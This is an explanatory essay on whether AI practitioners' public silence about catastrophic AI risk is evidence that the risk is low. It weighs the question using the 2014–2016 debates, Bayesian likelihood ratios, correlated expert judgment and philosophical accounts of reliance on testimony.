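# Is practitioner silence about catastrophic AI risk evidence that the risk is low?

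## The argument and its terms

The argument from practitioner silence is a common way of reasoning about the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Someone who hears this claim has no good way to check it, but does know that many thousands of people build AI for a living. They reason that if the danger were real, those people would know about it and would be speaking out loudly. Since most of them seem to be getting on with their jobs, the listener concludes that the danger is probably small.

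The magazine Popular Science published a full-length version of the argument in January 2015, after Bill Gates had joined Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in voicing worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reports the views of several machine learning specialists, on the ground that "If anyone knows whether it's time to panic, it's these researchers." They did not think it was. The article asks why anyone should let Gates persuade them otherwise if the people closest to the work treat superintelligence as a low priority.

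Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Practitioners do not warn of catastrophic AI risk.
2. Had the risk been substantial, they would have looked into it and recognised it.
3. Had they recognised it, they would have said so.
4. Had they said so, we would have heard.

Therefore the risk is probably not substantial.

A practitioner is someone who researches or builds AI systems in a university, company or public body. The term includes robotics professors and engineers who tune a shop's recommendations, as well as staff at the frontier labs, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable models. Frontier-lab staff see more than other practitioners and may have more to lose by talking, so what is true of them may not be true of the rest of the field. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction,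 permanent human disempowerment (people losing control of their future) or harm on a comparable scale. The term usually excludes job losses and biased software, even when they are serious.

"Substantial" is the vaguest word in the argument. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might see no reason to raise an alarm, while a member of the public might find 2% appalling. The researcher's silence would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that the risk is low by the other person's standard.

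If the three conditional premises held without exception, we could be certain that there is no substantial risk, because such a risk would have produced a warning and none came. Nobody thinks they do, since practitioners sometimes overlook risks, keep concerns to themselves or fail to get press coverage. The conclusion therefore says "probably", and how strong that "probably" is depends on likelihood ratios, which compare how expected the silence would be if the danger existed with how expected it would be if it did not. Premise 1 also claims more than outsiders can observe. They know only that no warning has reached them, which could be true even if researchers had posted warnings on their own websites that nobody read.

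Historians call this inference the argument from silence. It concludes that something is false or small because there are no reports of it. The historian Gilbert Garraghan, in a passage reprinted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024), accepted it only where the silent writer "would certainly have known" of the event. He listed ignorance, deliberate omission and lapse of memory as other explanations for a writer's silence. The argument about AI assumes that practitioners would have recognised the danger, which would rule out ignorance, and that they would have spoken about it, which would rule out deliberate omission.

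### Four silences and a denial

In this argument, silence means that a community gives no warnings about a hazard, whatever its members privately believe. At least four quite different situations can produce it, and they look the same from outside.

Practitioners may be silent because none of them has examined the question. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that for most of a career that began in 1986, he gave no thought to the harmful uses of his science because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He also thought he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. An outsider can infer almost nothing about the size of the danger from this kind of silence.

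Practitioners may also be silent because they have examined the risk and found little. This is the only situation in which silence reflects a judgment that the risk is low, as the argument assumes. It is hard to illustrate, since people who look for a hazard and don't find one seldom say so. The nearest example from the period comes from the White House science office, which in 2016 held workshops, including one on safety and control, asked for public comments and then issued a report. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, prints long extracts. In them, a government committee judges that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". This falls short of finding that the risk is small, because the committee's reason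 was that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

People may also worry about catastrophic risk but rank other problems higher. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) discusses a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, but disagreed about whether this made the problem important to work on. A researcher with other priorities could honestly talk about something else when a journalist asks what is wrong with AI.

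Finally, people may worry and keep quiet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, told Time magazine that colleagues had resigned themselves to a race between companies. Coxon said they kept their heads down even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control". *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) quotes the remark in an appeal to lab staff. Coxon is one person describing what former colleagues think, so the remark illustrates this kind of silence but doesn't show how common it is.

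A real profession will contain all four at once, in proportions that nobody can read off from the quiet itself.

Reasoned denial, unlike silence, is a stated argument that a hazard is small, and it counts as testimony. Garraghan disliked the label "negative argument" for the argument from silence because readers might think it rested on someone's explicit denial. An essay in the magazine Noema is an example of reasoned denial. It grants that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is not impossible, but calls it unlikely and gives reasons. Because silence gives readers no reasons to test, one informed person's denial can be worth more as evidence than the silence of a thousand colleagues who never considered the matter.

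### The exchanges of 2014 to 2016

The argument took its familiar public form largely in reaction to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on why very capable AI might be disastrous and hard to control. Both camps appealed to practitioners from the start. On the question of whether to worry, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) began with "Let's start with expert opinion" and then cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The scientists expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point in the century, and thought the date very hard to predict.

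Journalists on the other side relied on interviews. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* stated in March 2015 that few of "those who actually work in AI" had any great fear of superintelligence running out of control. The article mixes reasoned denial with silence. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, so superintelligence was moot for the foreseeable future. But generalizing from LeCun and two or three others to "those who actually work in AI" requires treating the silence of everyone the magazine had not asked as a lack of worry. Bengio, who was also quoted, complained about fear-mongering, which he thought might drive away students and investors. Eight years later he wrote that he had been looking the other way at the time.

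Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He objected that writers kept quoting the same few sceptics in their articles and never asked whether other researchers disagreed. The post listed ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Alexander included only full professors with highly cited work or well-respected industry scientists, and required several strong statements from each. The list included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well).

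The list refutes any claim that no practitioner had spoken. It also casts doubt on the premise that we would have heard, because these people had been on record, some of them for years, while the public read in magazines that real researchers were unconcerned. But a dozen names are weak evidence against the more modest claim that *most* practitioners gave no warning, and not everyone on the list was giving one. Alexander included anyone with strong views on "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", the singularity being the point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human reach. The list therefore includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity and welcomed the prospect.

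Alexander also claimed that the two camps barely disagreed. Sceptics held that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be idiotic, and the worried researchers agreed. LeCun, pressed to clarify, had allowed that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for some thought and precautionary measures. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found this encouraging. Alexander did admit to seeing less evidence than he would like that most researchers understood how quickly events might get out of hand. The post also quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had "never publicly evinced any concern before" were privately coming to think the issue very serious, which directly challenges the inference from silence. Russell named nobody,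 so readers had to rely on Russell's word.

In the comments under the post, one reader objected that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to enter the field, which makes their belief weak evidence. Alexander replied that we can't dismiss researchers as biased and outsiders as ignorant, because that leaves nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That reply is logically sound, but anyone who accepts it must also give up the argument from silence, which depends on researchers being reliable judges of the danger.

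In a submission collected by MIRI, Stephen Smith wrote on behalf of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, that most of these researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligent AI. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure this scepticism. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a rank it gives for sustained contributions to the field, asking when we will achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away, and 25% thought it would never happen.

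Etzioni regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he treated 92.5% of the replies as reassuring. He published the result under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied within weeks in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it was dangerous. Russell had taken part in the survey and ticked "more than 25 years", so he was counted among the unworried. Bostrom would have been counted there too, since he thought the usual expert forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Bostrom's own survey of highly cited researchers had asked about harm, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who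 answered saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome. They added that the worst of climate change is also decades away, and nobody dismisses it for that reason.

Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about the survey. A distant date is compatible with a large danger, and someone who ticks "more than 25 years" might belong to any of the four silences or to none. But this doesn't show that Etzioni was wrong about the danger. He also had an argument about the technology, which he gave that October in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He argued that deep learning excels where there are vast numbers of labelled examples, such as the 30 million positions used for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and that there is much more to intelligence than that. This is reasoned denial, and its soundness doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. In a response printed beneath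 Dafoe and Russell's reply, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and left the remaining differences for time to settle.

This is now history, but people still make the inference. In autumn 2025 Ananya Karanam, of University College London, contrasted "extinction narratives" with what researchers told her team when it asked what worried them most about AI. The answers to that question don't show researchers' lesser worries. The premise that practitioners are silent also looks weaker in 2026. That year, staff of the leading labs signed a public statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

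## How much silence should change a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, can put a number on the "probably" in the argument's conclusion. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% probability that a hazard is serious is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that it is for every nine that it isn't. Someone who learns that practitioners are silent multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

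odds after the silence = odds before × P(silence if the hazard is serious) ÷ P(silence if it is not)

Silence lowers the probability of a hazard if and only if silence is less likely with the hazard than without it. Statisticians get from the starting probability (the prior) to the revised one (the posterior) by multiplying the odds of the hazard by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of one half halves them.

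Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to the popular slogan. Suppose a warning from practitioners would make you more worried. That makes sense only if warnings are more likely when the hazard is serious than when it isn't. Practitioners either warn or stay silent, so silence must be less likely when the hazard is serious. The ratio is then below 1, and silence has to make you less worried.

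The amount may be tiny, though. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) suggested reading the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence. His main case was the fossil record. If two species descend from a common ancestor, intermediate forms must once have existed, so failing to find their fossils counts against common ancestry, but very little, because few animals fossilise and people find few of the fossils. If searchers had a one in ten chance of finding an intermediate fossil, finding none would multiply the odds of common ancestry by about 0.9. If an archaeologist had an 80% chance of finding the remains of a town, had it existed, finding none would multiply the odds that it existed by 0.2.

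So the inference depends on how good the search was, and the searcher may need to check that too. In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025), the psychologist Matan Mazor imagines a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. To check that their nose is working, the shopper sniffs a mandarin, which smells as it should, so the conclusion stands. People who reason from practitioner silence are relying on the practitioners' ability to notice danger, and they have no similar test at hand.

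In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024), Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect any. Brewer thinks such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related assumptions. That is a good reason to follow up a silence, for instance by finding out whether anyone has studied the hazard, but not to move the probability further than the likelihood ratio allows.

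### Experiments on missing evidence

Logic textbooks call this kind of reasoning a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Their stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that the textbook cases are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form can be reasonable. For example, few people object to the claim that a drug is safe because extensive tests found no side effects. In their experiment, people found arguments from negative evidence less convincing than arguments from positive evidence, but 50 clean tests persuaded them more than one did. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the approach to other classic fallacies and argued that their strength also depends on their content.

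Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, ran two further experiments at Cardiff University. In one, 73 students and staff read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The reliability of the source had about nine times as large an effect, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources (such as a research body) and 3.21 for unreliable ones (such as passers-by interviewed on television). But the negative arguments claimed, for example, that privatisation was *not* beneficial, which is different from a source having nothing to report. The small gap between positive and negative arguments may also partly reflect a general tendency, which Cherubini (2013) discusses, to overrate what is present compared with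 what is absent.

The other experiment came closer to testing real silence. It gave 72 undergraduates arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. In every case the students found negative evidence weaker than a plain positive statement, but how much weaker depended on the record. A timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if a station is missing, the train presumably doesn't stop there. Newspapers aren't expected to report every secret treaty, so the lack of a report is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

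Hahn and colleagues also describe a staff picnic whose organiser, asked whether Smith is coming, replies that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence either way if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, it means Smith is coming. Practitioner silence is likewise stronger evidence if someone has asked the whole field about the risk than if a magazine has interviewed four people.

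In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), Hsu, Horng and colleagues ran two experiments that varied how strongly participants should expect something to be missing. Participants distinguished coincidental absences from those that pointed to a real pattern, broadly as a simple Bayesian model predicts. They drew stronger conclusions from an absence when it was less expected.

In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) asked 325 British participants to imagine a politician ignoring a question about whether tax reforms had made the country richer. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no connection to the finance department, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, more so when the politician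 was the minister and when the setting was parliament. With starting assumptions supplied by a separate group of 49 people, the model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight versions of the story.

The model's predictions were less accurate in a study about office misconduct. When the silent man was an enemy of the accused, participants drew stronger conclusions from his silence if the two rarely saw each other at work than if they saw each other daily. The model had predicted the opposite. Young and colleagues suspected that loyalty among coworkers was involved, but had not found a version of the model that reproduced the result. Overall, people seem to adjust for who is silent and what that person would have known, though less reliably when several motives are involved. These findings don't show that people know the facts they would need to interpret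 silence from an unfamiliar profession.

### The warning probability

For AI, the question is how likely a warning would have been had the danger been serious. Call this the warning probability, *w*. It is the chance that practitioners would have looked into the hazard, multiplied by the chance that they would have recognised it if they looked, then by the chance that they would have spoken if they recognised it, and finally by the chance that their warning would have reached us:

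*w* = looked × recognised × spoke × reached

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's conditions for relying on others to have told you something cover much the same ground.

There is also a chance, *f*, that a warning would reach us whether or not the hazard was serious, because some people raise alarms about everything. If the hazard is not serious, the probability of silence is 1 − *f*. If it is serious, we hear nothing only if the chain from looking to reaching us broke somewhere and nobody raised one of these alarms, which has a probability of (1 − *w*) × (1 − *f*). Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 1 − *w*. This result assumes that such alarms are equally likely with or without the hazard, and independent of whether the chain breaks.

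The table starts from a 10% prior and works through two imaginary fields. The inputs are illustrative and are not estimates for AI.

| If the hazard is serious, the chance that practitioners... | Attentive field | Inattentive field |
|---|---|---|
| looked into it | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| recognised it, having looked | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| spoke, having recognised it | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| reached us, having spoken | 0.9 | 0.9 |
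| Warning probability, *w* | 0.518 | 0.054 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence, 1 − *w* | 0.482 | 0.946 |
| Probability of the hazard after silence | 5.1% | 9.5% |

Silence roughly halves the probability in the attentive field and hardly changes it in the inattentive one. The first effect may seem surprisingly modest, given that every link in the attentive field is strong. But lowering the probability from 10% to 1% would require a *w* of about 0.91, which means an average chance of nearly 98% at each of the four links. Strong links also can't make up for a weak one, because *w* can never exceed the smallest of the four chances. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone looked, silence can't lower a 10% prior below about 7.2%, even if practitioners are perfectly perceptive and outspoken.

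Historians use a similar multiplication. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Zachary Milstead, 2018) describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's method, which multiplies the chances that a writer would have noticed an event, that they would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and become known to historians. If all three are 0.9, the writer's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If all three are 0.67, the probability stays below 60%.

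Milstead applies the method to a Victorian argument about the gospels. The historian Eusebius did not mention that an earlier bishop, Papias, had referred to two of them, and the argument inferred from this that Papias had not done so. Because the argument relied on two silences, Milstead needed six chances instead of three. At 0.6 each, the argument had practically no force. Someone who has never read in a newspaper that AI researchers are worried is in a comparable position, because the researchers might not have spoken or the newspaper might not have reported it.

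Search planners apply the same 1 − *w* rule to maps of possible locations, and finding the wreck sometimes lets them check the results. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. After two years of failed searches, French investigators used a probability map by Stone, Keller and colleagues, described in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). The analysts represented the possible crash sites by 75,000 points. For each unsuccessful search, they multiplied the probability of every point by 1 minus the chance that the search would have detected the wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

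In one of the failed searches, two ships listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. A. H. Welsh, in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), thought that this search had probably passed over the crash site. The beacons had failed. Welsh wrote that the later searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as cleared. The reply, *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), agreed that the calculation should allow both for broken beacons and for working beacons that the ships had missed. Searchers using the new map found the wreckage within a week.

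### If silence reassures, warnings must alarm

If practitioners' silence lowers the probability of catastrophe, a warning from them must raise it. The prior is the average of the probabilities after silence and after a warning, weighted by how likely each is to occur. With a prior of 10%, if the probability after silence is below 10%, the probability after a warning must be above 10%.

Suppose that in the attentive field there is a 20% chance of a warning reaching us even if nothing is wrong. Silence lowers the probability from 10% to 5.1%, as before, while a warning raises it to about 25%. The rise is larger than the fall because a warning is less likely than silence. If the chance of a groundless warning were 50%, a warning would raise the probability only to about 14%, since readers would have good reason to discount it. Silence would still lower it to 5.1%, because people who would give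 groundless warnings are equally likely to stay silent whether or not something is wrong.

People who dismiss every warning of AI catastrophe as hype cannot consistently treat silence as evidence that the risk is low, though the two views are often held together. If AI researchers would give the same warnings whatever the facts, to promote their products or their own importance, then a warning carries no information, and neither does its absence. A sceptic can consistently dismiss some warnings as hype and still trust the silence of other people who would warn only for good reason, but must then take those people seriously if they do warn.

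The opposite mistake is to treat every outcome as confirmation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, then a senior California politician, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". If the absence of sabotage made a plot more likely, an act of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky adds that an absence may be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce the missing sign.

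### How many observers there really are

The argument from silence is appealing in large part because people think one researcher might miss a danger or keep quiet about it, but thousands surely would not.

The silence of many practitioners would be strong evidence that the risk is low if their silences were independent. Suppose that each of a thousand practitioners had a 1% chance of getting a warning to the public if the hazard was serious. The chance that all of them would fail is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, so their silence would come close to ruling out a serious hazard.

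But practitioners attend the same universities, read the same papers and often depend on the same few employers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something they share, such as a blind spot in their training or a fear for their careers, would have stopped all of them from warning about a serious hazard. The probability of silence given such a hazard is then at least 50%, however many people are in the field. A 10% prior falls to about 5.3%, and adding another million practitioners wouldn't noticeably lower it. The crash search had the same problem, since a hundred ships would have heard no more from dead beacons than two did.

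Research on combining expert opinions also finds that correlated errors limit how much a larger group helps. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) separates the error of a group's average into a part due to individual mistakes, which shrinks as the group grows, and a part due to correlation, which doesn't. For equally good experts, *N* people whose errors have correlation *r* are worth *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand experts are worth about ten. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that any number of perfect replicas are no more accurate than one expert, while many independent experts together come close to perfect information.

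Unanimity can be especially misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 will be wrong about five times in 100 million. If the hidden factors behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5, this happens about 1.5% of the time, or some 300,000 times as often.

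Real AI systems show the effect too. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test by Kohli in which nine leading language models, from seven model families, judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. That figure applies to those models and that task and can't be converted into a number for human researchers, but it shows how much a headcount can overstate the evidence.

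The same discount applies to people who speak. The more than 1,200 lab employees who signed the 2026 statement on slowing AI development also share training, colleagues and incentives, so they are not 1,200 independent witnesses. Whether they speak or stay silent, a few informed people from a different discipline, or with no stake in the industry, may provide more evidence than several hundred more members of the same community.

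### Low probabilities and large stakes

Even a sound argument from silence doesn't settle what to do. In the search for flight 447, the investigators asked Stone and colleagues where the wreck was likely to be, not how to divide up the search effort. A planner deciding that would also have to consider factors such as how long each part of the seabed would take to search.

In the simplest case, a precaution is worth its cost if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of the hazard, is greater than that cost. At a probability of 10%, the loss has to be more than ten times the cost, and at 5.1%, about twenty times. Silence in the attentive field therefore weakens the case for expensive precautions against moderate harms, but makes little difference if the possible loss is thousands of times larger than the cost. Even a large possible loss doesn't justify every precaution, because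 a precaution may not work or may create new dangers.

These percentages are the probability that the hazard is serious, not the probability of a catastrophe. If a serious hazard had a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe, a 5.1% probability that it is serious would mean roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe from that hazard.

### Limits of the model

The model treats a hazard as either present or absent, but real dangers vary in severity, and practitioners may be more likely to notice some levels of severity than others. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to no serious hazard, 8% to a moderate one and 2% to an extreme one. If the probability that practitioners would warn is 0.2 for the moderate hazard and 0.7 for the extreme one, silence reduces the 8% to 6.6% and the 2% to 0.6%. The extreme hazard loses more than two-thirds of its probability, and the moderate one less than a fifth.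 If the extreme hazard is instead harder to recognise, perhaps because it would come only from systems that nobody has built yet, silence reduces the probability of the extreme hazard, the outcome that matters most, by a smaller proportion than that of the moderate one.

The four inputs are also matters of judgment. Two people can agree on the formula, look at the same quiet profession and still arrive at 5% and 9.5%, because one thinks practitioners have studied the danger and the other doesn't. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows which facts they disagree about.

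Because *w* is a probability, 1 − *w* can't exceed 1, so in this model silence can lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Yet silence sometimes should raise it, as participants in the first study by Young and colleagues recognised when a politician failed to deny something embarrassing. To allow for such cases, one has to drop the assumption behind the shortcut and estimate separately how likely the silence would be with the hazard and without it.

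## When you can rely on others to have told you

People know many things only because nobody has told them otherwise. Most of us would say confidently, without checking, that no world war broke out this morning, because we would have heard. In the book chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), Sanford Goldberg says that in such cases we rely on "coverage", a community's reliability in finding out and passing on facts of a given kind.

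Anyone who argues from practitioner silence is claiming to have coverage of AI risk, meaning that practitioners would have told them if the risk were high. The 1 − *w* rule measures how far a silence should shift a probability. Goldberg set a higher bar, asking when a silence lets a hearer *know* that something isn't so.

Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, describes this reasoning as an inference from two beliefs: that you remember no report of the thing happening, and that you would have heard by now if it had. Goldberg calls the second the truth-to-testimony conditional. When someone tells you something directly, you can ask how they know, but when you rely on not having heard, there is no speaker to ask, so the inference depends almost entirely on whether the conditional is true.

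### Goldberg's five conditions

Goldberg lists five conditions that together are enough for a true belief of this kind to count as knowledge. Several of Palermos's everyday examples illustrate these conditions.

First, there has to be a source, meaning a group of people who tend to report on the matter. An office worker who saw Jim, the office gossip, yesterday and heard nothing about firings can be sure that the firm has fired none of their colleagues in the past few days. Without someone like Jim, hearing nothing in a few days of ordinary chat would be much weaker evidence. It isn't obvious who fills that role for AI. An engineer who tunes a shop's recommendations doesn't usually report on human extinction, just as a plumber doesn't usually report on the safety of dams. If the source is instead the much smaller group of researchers who study the danger, then the argument should be about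 their silence, but many of the warnings come from them.

The source must also reliably discover and publish the truth about the subject. Sports reporters follow the transfers of famous footballers closely, so a fan who heard nothing on last night's sports news about Lionel Messi signing for Real Madrid knows that he hasn't. The fan can't conclude the same about a reserve goalkeeper in the third division. AI practitioners are very good at finding out whether a new model beats an old one, and they publicise the result within hours. That record doesn't show that they are as good at finding out that a line of research will end in disaster.

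You can rely on a source to have told you about something only if it has had time to discover and report it. Someone who has had the radio on for 20 minutes and heard nothing about protests in the city centre can rule out a march that has been going on all morning, but not one that began in the last few minutes. With AI, it is hard to say when that time began. Researchers have had decades to think about intelligent machines in general but only months to study the newest systems, so silence about the systems of 2015 is poor evidence about those of 2026. Researchers also can't yet observe any danger from systems nobody has built.

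The hearer must also really have heard nothing from the people they are relying on. Parents can infer on a snowy morning that the school is open only if they really haven't received a message from it. Hearers can get this wrong because they rely on memory, and people forget reports they didn't take seriously. A magazine reader in 2015 might truthfully have said that the warnings came from Gates, Musk and Hawking, and not from AI researchers, but a reader who has since seen news of the lab employees' statement can't truthfully say that.

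The last condition is that a report would have reached the person relying on the silence. Palermos imagines a parent who knows that Madonna was still alive this morning because their daughter, who follows the singer closely on Twitter, looked fine at breakfast. Once the daughter leaves home, the parent loses that coverage, even though just as many people are tweeting about Madonna. The same silence from AI researchers can therefore be decent evidence for someone who reads their technical papers but nearly worthless for someone who reads only sports news.

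Goldberg offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, so a belief that fails one of them may still be well founded, but the hearer then needs some other reason to trust the silence.

Hearers also need an accurate sense of what their community would tell them. Goldberg thinks that two people with identical minds could differ in how reliable their beliefs are, because one lives in a society with better reporting. Palermos disagrees, arguing that society supplies only the background and that the reliability of the belief depends on whether each person has set their expectations correctly. On either view, expectations have to match what the sources do, and people presumably learn this by noticing which kinds of news reach them promptly and which reach them late. Hardly anyone has had such practice with professional warnings of human extinction. People who have learned when to expect news of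 wars and football transfers may not be able to tell whether they would have heard a warning of this kind.

### When having no evidence is evidence

In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) use Goldberg's account to argue that, under good coverage, a lack of evidence that would justify believing a claim is itself enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false. Many logic teachers would reject this inference.

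Their premise is that, for a high proportion of the claims in question, a hearer who relies on the source has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. Suppose a local radio station meets this standard for road closures, and a listener has no evidence that the bridge into town is shut. If the bridge were shut, the listener would have evidence of it, so the bridge is open. The premise also applies to the claim that the bridge is open, and since that claim is true, the listener must have evidence for it. The station has announced nothing about the bridge, so the evidence can only be the lack of an announcement.

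This goes well beyond Sober's modest reading of the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but doesn't contradict it, because nobody has coverage of extinct species. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, used the slogan to answer critics who pointed to the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Pedersen and Kallestrup think he wasn't justified in using it in that case.

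The words "a high proportion" matter for AI because a source can meet that standard on average while failing on an important claim. No source is perfect. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention the obituary of the elder George Bush that *Der Spiegel* put online by mistake in December 2012. If AI practitioners promptly report 99 out of 100 important facts about their systems, a sceptic could call that excellent coverage, but it doesn't help if the hundredth fact is a catastrophic danger they missed because it was unlike the rest. The fair comparison is with claims of the same kind, such as other professions' warnings about large hazards from their own products.

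Pedersen and Kallestrup also endorse a requirement that the philosopher Axel Gelfert calls epistemic penetration, which is that evidence has to spread beyond the source that first picked it up. A national news agency may get its foreign news from a global agency, which in turn relies on reporters in the field. If any of them fails to pass a story on, it doesn't reach newspaper readers. A warning about AI might start with one researcher, pass to a manager or into a technical paper, and reach the public only if a journalist reads the paper and an editor thinks it is a story. The warnings from the worried researchers on Alexander's list had got through the early stages but had not reached the public.

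Reasoning from silence can also be circular. Kallestrup (2016) argues in *Knowing from not knowing* that reasoning from ignorance can yield knowledge when someone would have known had things been otherwise, and knows this independently. A person can't infer from researchers' silence that they have examined the danger, and then find that silence reassuring because they have examined it. Evidence that they looked has to come from somewhere else, such as published studies or a survey.

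### Joshi on social pressure

All this assumes that people who know something relevant are free to pass it on. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that pressure against sharing evidence is a defeater, a reason to be less confident in a belief one already holds. It is usually a partial defeater, so the believer should be less sure but needn't give up the belief.

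Joshi's main example is a dam that brings power and irrigation to a community, and prestige to local politicians, so nobody welcomes doubts about it. Three engineers look after it. All three know two reasons to think the dam will hold: the materials are right and the structural engineering is sound. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. The first knows that rainfall has been unusually high, the second that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. If every reason has equal weight, each engineer has two reasons to think the dam is safe and one to think it is dangerous, and sensibly concludes that it will hold. Together, though, they have three reasons to think it is dangerous and only two to think it is safe. They reach the wrong answer because each keeps one worrying fact private, not because any of them is incompetent or dishonest.

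Joshi argues that an engineer who knows about the pressure should suspect something of the sort and be less confident than their own evidence would warrant. Joshi compares the situation to drawing ten marbles from the top of a shaken jar of a hundred and getting eight blue and two red. Normally that would be a good reason to think that most of the marbles are blue. But if the red ones are heavier and tend to sink, so that a red marble is only a quarter as likely as a blue one to end up near the top, then eight blue and two red is about what an evenly mixed jar would produce. The problem is that the sample is biased, not that ninety marbles are still in the jar, since a fair sample of ten can be good evidence about a hundred.

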